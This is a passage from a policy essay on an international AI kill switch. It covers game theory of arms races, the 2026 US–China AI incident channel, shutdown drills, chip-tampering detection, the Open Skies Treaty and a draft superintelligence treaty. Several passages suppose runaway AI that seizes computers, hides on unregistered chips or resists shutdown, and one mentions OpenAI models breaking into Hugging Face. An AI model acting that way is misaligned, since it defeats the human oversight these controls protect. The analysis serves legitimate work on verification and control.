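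Washington could also send information that China can use even if it doesn't believe the rest of the message, such as a list of the computers the AI has taken over and instructions for blocking it. China could check the list against its own network traffic. A government behind the attack could send the same kind of message, but an accurate list would help defeat its own attack. The players in RAND's exercise wanted to isolate compromised data centres whoever was to blame, so China would often want this information whether or not Washington was behind the attack.

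Cheap talk can do more when the danger comes mainly from mutual fear. In a simple example, each of two rival governments is one of ten equally likely kinds and knows only its own kind. The most aggressive kind always races to build AI. The next keeps an agreement only if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is below 10 per cent, the next below 20 per cent, and so on up to the most trusting, which accepts any chance below 90 per cent. Since one kind in ten always races, the chance is at least 10 per cent, so the second kind races too. That raises the chance to 20 per cent, so the third kind also races. This continues until all ten race, although nine of them would have preferred mutual restraint.

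Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström analysed this kind of spiral in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004). In their model, a small chance of facing a government that will arm regardless can make an arms race certain. But if such governments are rare enough, letting the two sides first exchange messages that don't directly affect either side's gains or losses can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero.

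Robert Aumann gave a reason for caution in 1990. In the earlier stag hunt with a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, a state that races gets 79 if its rival holds back and 53 if its rival races too, so it would promise restraint even if it had already decided to race. Governments bent on arming can also lie in Baliga and Sjöström's model, where talk succeeds only because such governments are few. That condition may hold for two states that both dread runaway AI, but probably not for two that each expect to win the race.

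### The channel of September 2026

The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to resume official talks on AI after a two-year gap. In September, before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, American negotiators proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the effort.

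The White House announced the result late on Friday, 25 September, and China confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both texts, which are nearly identical. Each announces a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November. The main difference is that the American text calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, while *Urgent* (2026), the announcement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, refers only to AI. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The difference probably has little practical effect, since the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, but it is not a promising sign for agreeing on what counts as an incident.

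Neither text contains such a definition. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear what would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The 1971 nuclear accidents agreement settled both points and added a duty to make the weapon safe.

The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In an emergency this might matter more than the AI channel, because military officers would decide whether they were under attack. But China declined to use a military line in 2023.

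Washington has set limits on where the talks can lead. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That position allows for warnings, but a jointly controlled switch would be hard to reconcile with it.

On 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It cites Christopher LaRoche,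 who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The published results were thin, and the two governments described them differently. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for closer coordination against safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. It does not mention the incident channel, military AI or a session of the new dialogue.

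The most concrete result was the understanding that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, which Bessent announced on American television the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both countries observed this, a runaway system would have access to fewer weapons, and a person would have to approve any attack prompted by a false alarm.

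BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety, though the Chinese account mentions no guardrails. The presidents' public positions also differed. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi stressed human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

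By early December neither government had published a threshold for alerts, a procedure for answering them or a list of contacts. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the think tanks expected

Specialists in both countries had asked for different amounts of cooperation. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) wanted the talks to stay a modest exchange between technical experts. Each side would describe how it tests models and reduces their risks, and neither would make its precautions conditional on the other's. They thought even a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was too much to hope for in the next phase, but they allowed for a commitment to get in touch when something urgent happened. The September channel goes about as far as that commitment.

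MacCarthy and Schonander want each side to include both technical experts and political officials. At the last official talks, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into trade and politics. An incident channel could fail in the same way if an engineer at one end reached a diplomat at the other.

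Xiao Qian, who helps to run Tsinghua University's international security centre in Beijing, also favours practical work that can go on alongside competition. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone so long without official talks while incidents multiplied.

In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), written before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, proposed an "AI red phone", while admitting that such lines between the two countries have a mixed record. It also wanted the two countries to agree on what counts as a "genuine security threat", as distinct from commercial competition, starting with a narrow definition and widening it later. Chinese state television had recently asked for much the same distinction,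 so there may be room for a deal. The September talks produced a red phone but no agreed definition.

They think Beijing has a selfish reason to take part. Chinese leaders probably believe they can manage their own laboratories and worry more that an American company under pressure from investors will release something it cannot control. If so, Beijing has more reason to answer an AI alert than it had to discuss its balloon.

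The same think tank suggested that American officials open the talks with a technical briefing on how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and let the Chinese ask questions. This would be a low-risk way to practise. The incident is over and much of it is already public, so Washington has less to gain from slanting its account, and Chinese experts could check many of the answers.

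## Inspection, testing and hidden capacity

Before relying on a kill switch, each government would want to know that the switch works, that the other side has not secretly disabled it, and that the other side has no important computing power that the switch cannot shut down.

### Shutdown drills

The most direct way to test a switch is to use it on one data centre. If chips run on operating licences, the licensing authority could stop signing licences for that site and see whether its chips stop when their allowances run out. The other government could check the result from the site's electricity use. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, according to a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Stopping 10,000 of them should cut the site's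 consumption by at least 7 megawatts. An owner could secretly keep the chips running on generators, which the grid meter wouldn't register, but working chips also give off heat, which is harder to hide.

Shutdown drills are expensive. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a data centre with 100,000 of them holds chips worth roughly $3.1 billion. If the chips last four years, each idle day wastes about $2.1 million of their value, and a six-hour drill wastes about $535,000. The owner also loses business, and a drill on chips that serve a hospital could hurt people if the backup failed. Owners would prefer to test a few chips at a quiet hour, but that would not show whether a whole country's systems can stop together.

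A few successful drills are also weak evidence that a switch is reliable. A switch that fails one time in ten has a 35 per cent chance of passing ten drills in a row. It takes about 30 straight successes to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in ten, and about 300 to be equally confident that it is below one in a hundred. These figures assume that a drill resembles an emergency, but in a drill the owner is cooperating and the AI is probably not resisting.

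An owner who knows the date of a drill can move important work elsewhere and make sure that only untampered chips are tested. A surprise drill is a better test, but it might look like an attack for the first few minutes. One compromise would be to agree on the number of drills each year, draw the sites at random and give an hour's warning over the incident channel.

### Tampering and random sampling

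An owner could pass every drill and still keep altered chips in another hall. Aarne and Petrie describe three ways to get them: corrupting the factory so that it produces chips with a hidden flaw, diverting good chips to a secret site and altering them there, and altering chips inside a known data centre.

To protect the factory, each major bloc would keep a representative there at all times, and someone other than the manufacturer would test every security processor. Assigning chips at random to testing sites and customers would make it hard for a cheater to steer a bad batch to itself. In data centres, inspectors would check randomly chosen chips for tampering, and sealed cameras would monitor the racks. The chips could also log when they were on or off, so an owner would have to explain any gaps.

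Inspectors cannot take every chip apart, so Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. Let p be the share of chips that inspectors sample and n the number of altered chips. Each altered chip escapes with probability 1 − p, and all of them escape with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of picking at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a state alters 1,000 chips and inspectors sample one in every 1,000 of its chips, the chance that they miss all the altered ones is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. They therefore have about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one.

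| Altered chips | Caught when sampling 1 in 1,000 | Caught when sampling 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Inspecting a sample of chips works well against a state that wants to run a large secret project, since the project would need thousands of altered chips. It is nearly useless against a state that wants to smuggle a powerful model out of controlled hardware, which Aarne and Petrie think might take only one compromised device.

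The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they pick. If they recognise only half, the chance of detection falls from 63 per cent to 39. Testing a fresh sample of installed chips every quarter would raise the 63 per cent to 98 over a year. But a year may be too long, because whether cheating is worthwhile depends partly on how soon the other side finds out.

### Registers and missing chips

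Inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so they need a register. Aarne and Petrie would register chips, data centres, chip factories and some chipmaking machines, and inspect them at random. New chips are easy to register because few factories can make them. Officials can track each chip from the factory through every sale to the building where its owner installs it. Scher and colleagues would count a broken chip as working until someone had witnessed its destruction, since owners could otherwise report working chips as broken and keep them.

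Chips already in use would need a census, based mainly on manufacturers' sales records, and some would not be found. If the records show 5 million chips sold and inspectors find 4.9 million, the census has accounted for 98 per cent of them, but the missing 100,000 could be in landfill, in thousands of small offices or in one secret data centre.

Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. That range is so wide that the estimate is a poor basis for a register of chips.

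Scattered chips are much less dangerous than chips working together, and a large cluster is hard to hide. Scher and colleagues estimate how long clusters of different sizes would take to complete a training run of 10^24 arithmetic operations, the most their draft treaty would allow. They also judge which methods would help a foreign government find each one.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Most useful ways to find it | Registered by |
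|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Satellites, power use, sales records | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Satellites, power use, sales records | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Sales records, inspections, informants | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Sales records, inspections, informants | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Sales records, informants | Year 2 |

Clusters of about 1,000 chips look the most troublesome because they are too small for satellites to find reliably but could finish a forbidden training run in under two weeks.

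Aarne and Petrie think a census could reduce the unaccounted-for computing power to roughly what is available from consumer graphics cards anyway. But they concede that nobody could conclusively prove that a rival had no secret government data centre, because a government can press companies to falsify their records. They would rely on intelligence agencies to look for other signs, such as AI researchers who suddenly change their habits or an old factory that uses too much electricity.

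Missing chips would weaken a kill switch in two ways. A runaway AI could survive on them, and a government with a hidden reserve could keep working through a shutdown that stopped its rival.

### The Open Skies Treaty

Most of these checks require a government to let its rival's inspectors in. The United States and Russia let each other's inspectors fly over their territory for almost 19 years.

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and let each other photograph them from the air. He hoped to ease fears of a surprise attack. Soviet leaders preferred control posts at ports and railway junctions, and would consider aerial photography only in the last stage of disarmament. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, and countries signed the Treaty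 on Open Skies in March 1992. It took effect in January 2002 and eventually had 34 members.

Members could fly unarmed aircraft over any part of each other's territory. NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies* and the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020) describe the main rules:

- Each state had to accept a yearly quota of flights: 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and 12 or fewer for the others. A state's right to fly over others could not exceed the quota it accepted, and it could not request more than half of any other state's quota.
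- Visitors gave at least 72 hours' notice of their arrival and submitted a flight plan at least 24 hours before take-off. They had to finish within 96 hours of arriving.
- The aircraft could carry four kinds of sensor: optical cameras, video cameras, infrared scanners and ground-mapping radar. A state that wanted to use new technology had to demonstrate it to the other members and get their unanimous approval.
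- Officials from the host country took part in the flight.
- The host received a copy of everything the sensors recorded, and other members could buy the data.

The host therefore knew what its visitors had learned. The three-day notice period also gave it time to suspend sensitive exercises. A host could not hide an airfield in that time, but it would have plenty of time to change the software in a data centre.

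Members flew more than 1,500 missions but argued about the rules for years, as Davis recounts in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*. One dispute began after Russia's 2008 war with Georgia, when Russia recognised the Georgian regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states. The treaty prohibited flights within 10 kilometres of the border of a non-member state, so from 2010 Russia refused flights along its border with the two regions. Other members rejected this because accepting it would have meant treating the regions as countries. In 2012 Georgia banned Russian flights over its territory.

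The other dispute concerned Kaliningrad, Russia's heavily armed exclave between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014 Russia limited flights over it to 500 kilometres, saying that a Polish flight had endangered civil aircraft. In 2017 the United States limited Russian flights over Hawaii and stopped Russian crews from staying overnight at two air bases. Russia then closed some of its own airfields to American crews.

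No regular flights took place in 2018. Davis attributes this to the Georgian dispute, which kept members from agreeing on quotas. The Congressional Research Service points instead to Washington's refusal to approve Russia's new digital cameras. Flights resumed in 2019. In May 2020 the Trump administration, citing Russian violations, announced that the United States would leave the treaty, and it left on 22 November. Russia objected that Washington could still get images from its NATO allies. President Putin signed the law on Russia's withdrawal in June 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021), and Russia left that December.

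The treaty did not limit any weapons, so a flight could not show that a state had too many tanks or missiles, and the members' quarrels were mostly about the flights themselves. Each new restriction was small, and the other side could respond with a similar one. The United States also lost little by leaving, because it had satellites and its departure did not free Russia to build anything it could not have built before. Small European states without satellites had more to lose.

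An AI agreement limited to visits and data exchanges could gradually weaken in the same way. A binding limit would give states more reason to stay, though not always enough. In 2019 the United States also left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of missiles. But Open Skies flights continued for years after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, which suggests that routine inspections can survive a serious crisis.

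### When proof helps an attacker

A photograph of an airfield may reassure a rival, but it also helps the rival target the airfield. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this tradeoff between reassurance and exposure is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. For an agreement to work, monitoring must reveal enough that the first state would not gain by cheating, but not so much that the second would do better to use what it learned to attack or to build up its own forces.

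Leaving out a discount for the future, the first condition is:

[λ + t(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and t is the chance that monitoring detects it. G is the cheat's gain from success compared with being caught, k is the cost of the programme, and S is the most the other side can offer for keeping the agreement. The cheat loses S if the programme succeeds, because the new weapons then become obvious, and also if the programme fails and monitoring detects it.

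With a 20 per cent chance of success, S at 40, G at 100 and k at 5, the temptation term on the right-hand side is 15, and monitoring must detect cheating at least 22 per cent of the time. If better technology doubles the chance of success to 40 per cent, the required detection rate rises to 79 per cent.

The second condition limits how much inspection is possible. If inspectors could reach a detection rate of 50 per cent before they learned enough to make an attack worthwhile, an agreement would be possible in the first case but not in the second, even though both states might still prefer one to an arms race.

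Coe and Vaynman apply this to Iraq, which had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. The office responsible for concealing those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so full inspections would have exposed his security arrangements while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman cite research that found no evidence for the more familiar explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons.

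The negotiations for the INF Treaty went better. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. It later proposed intrusive inspections at a single factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Moscow came to think inspections would embarrass its military more than weaken it.

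A kill switch would be harder to inspect safely than that factory. To trust it, China would need to know where America's data centres are, how many chips each contains and where each can be shut off. China could use the same information to choose targets and disable them. Inspectors could use the missile sensor to learn what they needed without seeing what the owner wanted to hide, but they can't check a shut-off point without knowing where it is. A live drill would also reveal which services fail, where the work moves and how long a restart takes.

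Even routine records can reveal sensitive information. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that patterns in chip availability and outages may show how reliable a country's computing is, and that AI will make such inferences easier, including from old data. A state that fears this will share less, so its rival will have more doubts and ask for more access, which will make the first state more fearful.

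Coe and Vaynman suggest using a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust that inspector, even though the CIA reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq. For some checks, inspectors could test sampled chips in a neutral laboratory without entering the data hall they came from. Operating licences would let a rival stop chips without knowing where they are, as long as the chips have the lock.

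How much checking is enough is partly a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections.

### The draft superintelligence agreement

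The draft by Scher and colleagues shows what a demanding inspection system might look like. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. The draft limits AI training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
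| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

The ban is strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared building. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so smaller clusters could not easily break the ban. Each country would submit a register of its clusters within 120 days, update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check whether it matched the owner's description.

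If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. The draft also allows for chips that the coalition's Executive Council could disable remotely. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and both would have to agree, so this would amount to a jointly controlled kill switch.

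A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspicious site within 24 hours of the council's order, up to 20 times a year. The serious weakness is that the council acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this part, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's council vote against it. Even 24 hours is a long delay, because 100,000 chips could finish a banned training run in three hours. Officials could, however, watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime.

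The timetable is doubtful too. Under the treaty text, countries have 120 days to find and gather all covered clusters, but according to an appendix, finding the smallest could take up to two years. The draft also allows lighter inspections of sensitive military sites, where a government would be most likely to hide something.

Scher and colleagues admit that there is no political will for the agreement yet. They also expect the 16-chip limit to be difficult to enforce, because clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be hard to find. Better training methods have also been cutting the computation needed to reach a given level of ability about threefold a year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match the results of a run of 10^24 operations with one of 10^22, which needs no approval. The draft therefore bans research into more efficient training, though Scher and colleagues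 dislike the idea and accept that a few researchers with ordinary computers could evade the ban.

They also concede that checking whether someone is training a new model is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. They thought this acceptable because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, a judgement that is much harder to defend now. The gap is even bigger for a kill switch, since a runaway AI may be a finished model running on chips that inspectors have already approved.

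## Whether each side gains by keeping or breaking the agreement

Inspectors may catch a government cheating only after it has built up a lead in the AI race. A government tempted to cheat will therefore consider how much it would gain by winning, how likely it is to win, and how likely the race is to end in disaster. Aarne and Petrie combine these factors in a formula that shows when a government gains more by keeping an agreement than by breaking it.

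### When keeping the agreement pays

The formula comes from the same small model as the earlier payoff tables for the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, but it works for any values. The result depends on four quantities:

- U(C) is the value to a state of both sides keeping the agreement. Aarne and Petrie set it at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race safely. If U(W) is 2, the state values dominance twice as highly as the agreement.
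- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI. A catastrophe is worth 0.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the state that breaks the agreement first goes on to win, provided there is no catastrophe. Losing is also worth 0.

A state that breaks the agreement gets something only if it avoids a catastrophe and then wins. Its expected payoff is therefore the value of winning multiplied by the probabilities of those two things, and keeping the agreement pays when:

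U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

In Aarne and Petrie's main case, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement (U(W) = 1.5), and the probability of doom, P(doom), is 0.1. A side then gains by breaking the agreement only if its probability of winning after doing so, P(W|D), is above 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74, which is odds of almost three to one. If winning is worth twice as much as keeping the agreement, the threshold falls to 1 / (2 × 0.9), or about 0.56, and a small head start is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

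| Value of winning, U(W) | Limit at 5% risk | Limit at 10% risk | Limit at 30% risk | Limit at 60% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.95 | None needed |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.71 | None needed |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

A limit below 0.5 means that a state would break the agreement even without a head start.

Aarne and Petrie set U(W) at 1.5 as a compromise. A state that mainly wants to keep what it has would put it near 1, while one that always wants more territory and resources might put it between 2 and 10. For P(doom), they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median answer gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise this to 10 per cent because the respondents allowed for international cooperation and probably left out wars that competition over AI might cause. Both figures are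 judgements, and the limit depends heavily on U(W). If U(W) rises from 1.5 to 2, P(doom) must rise from 10 per cent to about 33 per cent to keep the limit near 0.74.

If the risk is high enough, no head start makes cheating worthwhile. Even a state certain to win would gain nothing if U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) were below 1, which means:

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W)

The threshold is a third when U(W) is 1.5, a half when it is 2, and two thirds when it is 3. Aarne and Petrie print the threshold as 1/U(W), which does not follow from their own inequality and matches the correct formula only when U(W) is 2. When U(W) is 3, their version gives a third, but even at a risk of 40 per cent, a side certain to win would expect 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 from breaking the agreement, compared with 1 from keeping it. The mistake makes agreements look safer as the prize grows, when they become harder to keep. It does not affect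 their figure of 0.74.

Counting defeat as worth nothing also makes the agreement look better than it is. If a defeated state kept, say, 30% of what the agreement had given it, the limit in the main case would fall from 0.74 to about 0.68.

### What a working switch adds

In this model, the victim of a breach can respond only by racing too. Aarne and Petrie's formula has no term for a kill switch, but a simple illustration can add one. Let q be the probability that the victim halts the defector's AI in time, leaving it with nothing. The defector's payoff then shrinks by a factor of 1 − q, and keeping the agreement pays when:

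U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) × (1 − q) < 1

If U(W) is 3, P(doom) is 0.1 and P(W|D) is 0.8, the temptation to cheat is strong. Without a switch, breaking the agreement is worth 2.16, more than twice as much as keeping it. With a switch, breaking it is worth less than keeping it if q, the probability that the switch works, exceeds 1 − 1/2.16, or about 0.54, so a switch that worked only slightly more often than it failed would be enough.

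That is hard because the victim must detect the breach early, its leaders must be willing to act, and the switch must work on chips that the defector has had time to alter. If each of these has an independent 80 per cent chance of happening, q is only 0.51. At 85 per cent each, it is 0.61.

The cheating state must also lose something when the switch stops it. If the victim turns the systems back on after a while and the cheating state ends up with half of what the agreement gave it, q must be above 0.70 in the same example. If the cheating state could return to the agreement on the old terms, no switch that sometimes failed would deter it, because it could gain a lot by cheating and would lose nothing if stopped. Deterrence therefore requires a further penalty, such as a longer shutdown or more intrusive inspections. These calculations also leave out the temptation to press the switch first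 for advantage.

### Why the threat of later punishment weakens

States often keep agreements because they expect to deal with each other again. A country that raises its tariffs this year can expect its partners to raise theirs next year. The prospect of retaliation is a weaker deterrent if a single breach could win the contest for good, since the loser may never get the chance to respond.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study this problem for RAND. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. Two countries each choose between a careful pace of development and a faster, riskier one. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. A careful country facing a fast rival has a probability x of getting there first, where x is less than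 a half. If either country chooses the fast pace, both pay a cost c for the added danger. If the countries choose only once, each does better by speeding up, whatever the other does, when:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 40. A country that speeds up alone raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 80 per cent, which is worth 0.3 × (100 − 40) = 18. If the shared loss from speeding up is 10, both countries speed up. If it is 25, each prefers to stay careful as long as the other does.

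Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again every round until AGI arrives. In the version where they can punish each other, both start out careful, but if either speeds up, both race from then on. Suppose a round lasts a year and ordinary AI progress earns each country 5 a year if both are careful, 4 if both race, and 6 if it speeds up alone. With a shared cost of 10, the threat of punishment keeps both careful as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any given year is below about 55 per cent. With a shared cost of 3, that threshold drops to 25 per cent. Above the threshold, a country that speeds up is too likely to win the prize before it loses much from the end of cooperation.

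By this reasoning, an agreement is easier to keep when both governments think AGI is many years away. As AGI seems to get closer, the same threat of punishment deters less. A kill switch could help then because it acts on the current attempt and doesn't depend on the victim being able to retaliate later. But the victim has to detect the breach first, and Abraham and colleagues stress that punishment also fails without reliable detection.

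The model simplifies heavily by assuming that AGI is certain to arrive eventually, with the same probability each round, and that both countries agree on the risks and rewards. If each year of research made AGI more likely, cooperation that was stable at first could break down later.

### Checking the rules or building them into the chips

Aarne and Petrie compare two broad kinds of agreement. In a verification-only agreement, chips help each state prove what it is doing, but nothing physically stops it from breaking the rules. If one state cheats, the others respond by other means, possibly by abandoning the rules too. In a rule-binding agreement, the chips block forbidden work and accept new rules only with the required signatures.

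Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification-only agreements would probably be more stable than rule-binding ones. Rule-binding agreements look stronger because no government can simply order its engineers to ignore the rules. But under a verification-only agreement, the rules aren't built into the chips, so the victim can start racing the day it detects cheating. The cheat therefore gains little, and its chance of winning after defecting, P(W|D), stays close to a half.

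If the chips enforce the rules, a state that wants to cheat must first bypass their locks. Altering chips one by one would be slow, but a software flaw might let a state unlock a huge number of its own chips at once while its rival's chips stayed locked. The rival might need months to find its own bypass. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of such a one-sided bypass might keep major states from joining.

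Suppose that U(W) is 2 and P(doom) is 0.1, so the limit on P(W|D) is 0.56. A verification-only agreement that kept P(W|D) to 0.55 would just hold. Under a rule-binding agreement, a successful escape might give the cheat an 80 per cent chance of winning and an expected payoff of 1.44. If a failed attempt left the state with a payoff of 0.8, the agreement would hold only while the chance of escaping was below about 31 per cent. If failed attempts went unnoticed and had no consequences, any chance of success would make an attempt worthwhile.

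Verification-only agreements have a different weakness, which is that both states keep large numbers of unrestricted chips they could immediately turn to forbidden work. If one side cheated, the agreement could collapse within days and start a race more dangerous than the one it had replaced. That danger might help the agreement last, since a higher probability of existential catastrophe from AI makes breaking it less attractive.

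Aarne and Petrie see a case for binding rules in one situation, where a state could win decisively, or cause a catastrophe, before anyone could respond. If monitoring worked almost in real time, the state might have only hours to do either, and in 2025 they did not find such speed particularly plausible. The case for binding rules would be stronger if AI could turn a short period of unrestricted computing into a lasting military lead.

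Two states might rely mainly on verification and keep a kill switch for emergencies, which would leave fewer permanent locks for a cheating state to escape. But a state that had secretly removed the switch from its own chips could still shut down its rival's chips, so there would still be a risk of one side escaping the switch while the other remained subject to it.

An agreement must also survive small breaches and honest mistakes. In the model, a state either complies fully or cheats, but real governments will refuse an inspection, lose some chips or quietly study how to defeat a lock. Once inspectors find one secret data centre, the other side will wonder how many more there are. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the offender could help rebuild trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time. Denying operating licences to any missing chips would also help.

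### Why a leader might refuse to join

A state well ahead in AI may prefer to try to win the race rather than accept an equal agreement. Suppose it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, again with a U(W) of 1.5 and a P(doom) of 0.1. Staying out is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, so it refuses to join an agreement worth 1. If it thought P(doom) was 0.2, staying out would be worth 0.96 and it would join.

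The laggard could offer concessions that make the agreement worth more to the leader. In the first case, anything worth more than 0.08 would be enough. If U(W) is 2, the leader expects 1.44 from racing and the laggard expects 2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.36, for a total of 1.8. The agreement is worth 2 in total, so both can do better than racing if concessions transfer value without loss. If U(W) is 3, the total from racing rises to 2.7, and no division of 2 can give both sides as much as they expect from racing. Concessions can work only if U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) is below 2.

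The concessions a laggard might make depend on what the agreement is meant to protect. Aarne and Petrie describe guarantees that preserve the balance of power, for example by capping each side's computing power or requiring the leader to share its best models. The laggard could pay a market price for access to those models. Leaders would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee, which would let them keep advancing as long as they did not build weapons that threatened other states' survival or disabled their nuclear deterrents.

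The lagging state has good reason to distrust a sovereignty guarantee. Negotiators can ban the weapons they foresee, such as advanced missile defences, but the leading state might later invent others. By then the lagging state could be too weak to object. It therefore does better to press for a share of power while it still has the military and economic strength to bargain.

A leader may also want an agreement because it preserves a lead. If both states pause, the leader will probably still develop superintelligence first. In the model that Roussel and colleagues use, a race won by a state that cut corners on safety has a 15 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Suppose that the winner takes everything, the outcome depends heavily on ability, and the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice. Their formulas imply that the leader would match a rival's pause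 if the harm from a catastrophe equalled even 4 per cent of the value of a safe win. The laggard would match the leader's pause only if the harm were more than about three times that value.

The two models produce opposite results because the leader gives up its advantage by joining in Aarne and Petrie's model but keeps it in Roussel and colleagues'. If the United States were ahead, it might therefore prefer a treaty that froze computing power at present levels to one that made the two countries equal. China would then be the side that needed concessions.

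### Making a promise of restraint believable

If the leader stays out, or joins on terms that preserve its lead, its rival may fear for its survival and attack before the leader grows too strong. To make an American promise of restraint credible, Patell and Guest consider costly signals, which other states may believe because they are expensive to send or to betray. They distinguish four types, following the political scientist Kai Quek:

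| Type of signal | When the state pays | Whether keeping its word changes the cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public pledge |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | The upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it gets the money back if it keeps its word | A deposit |

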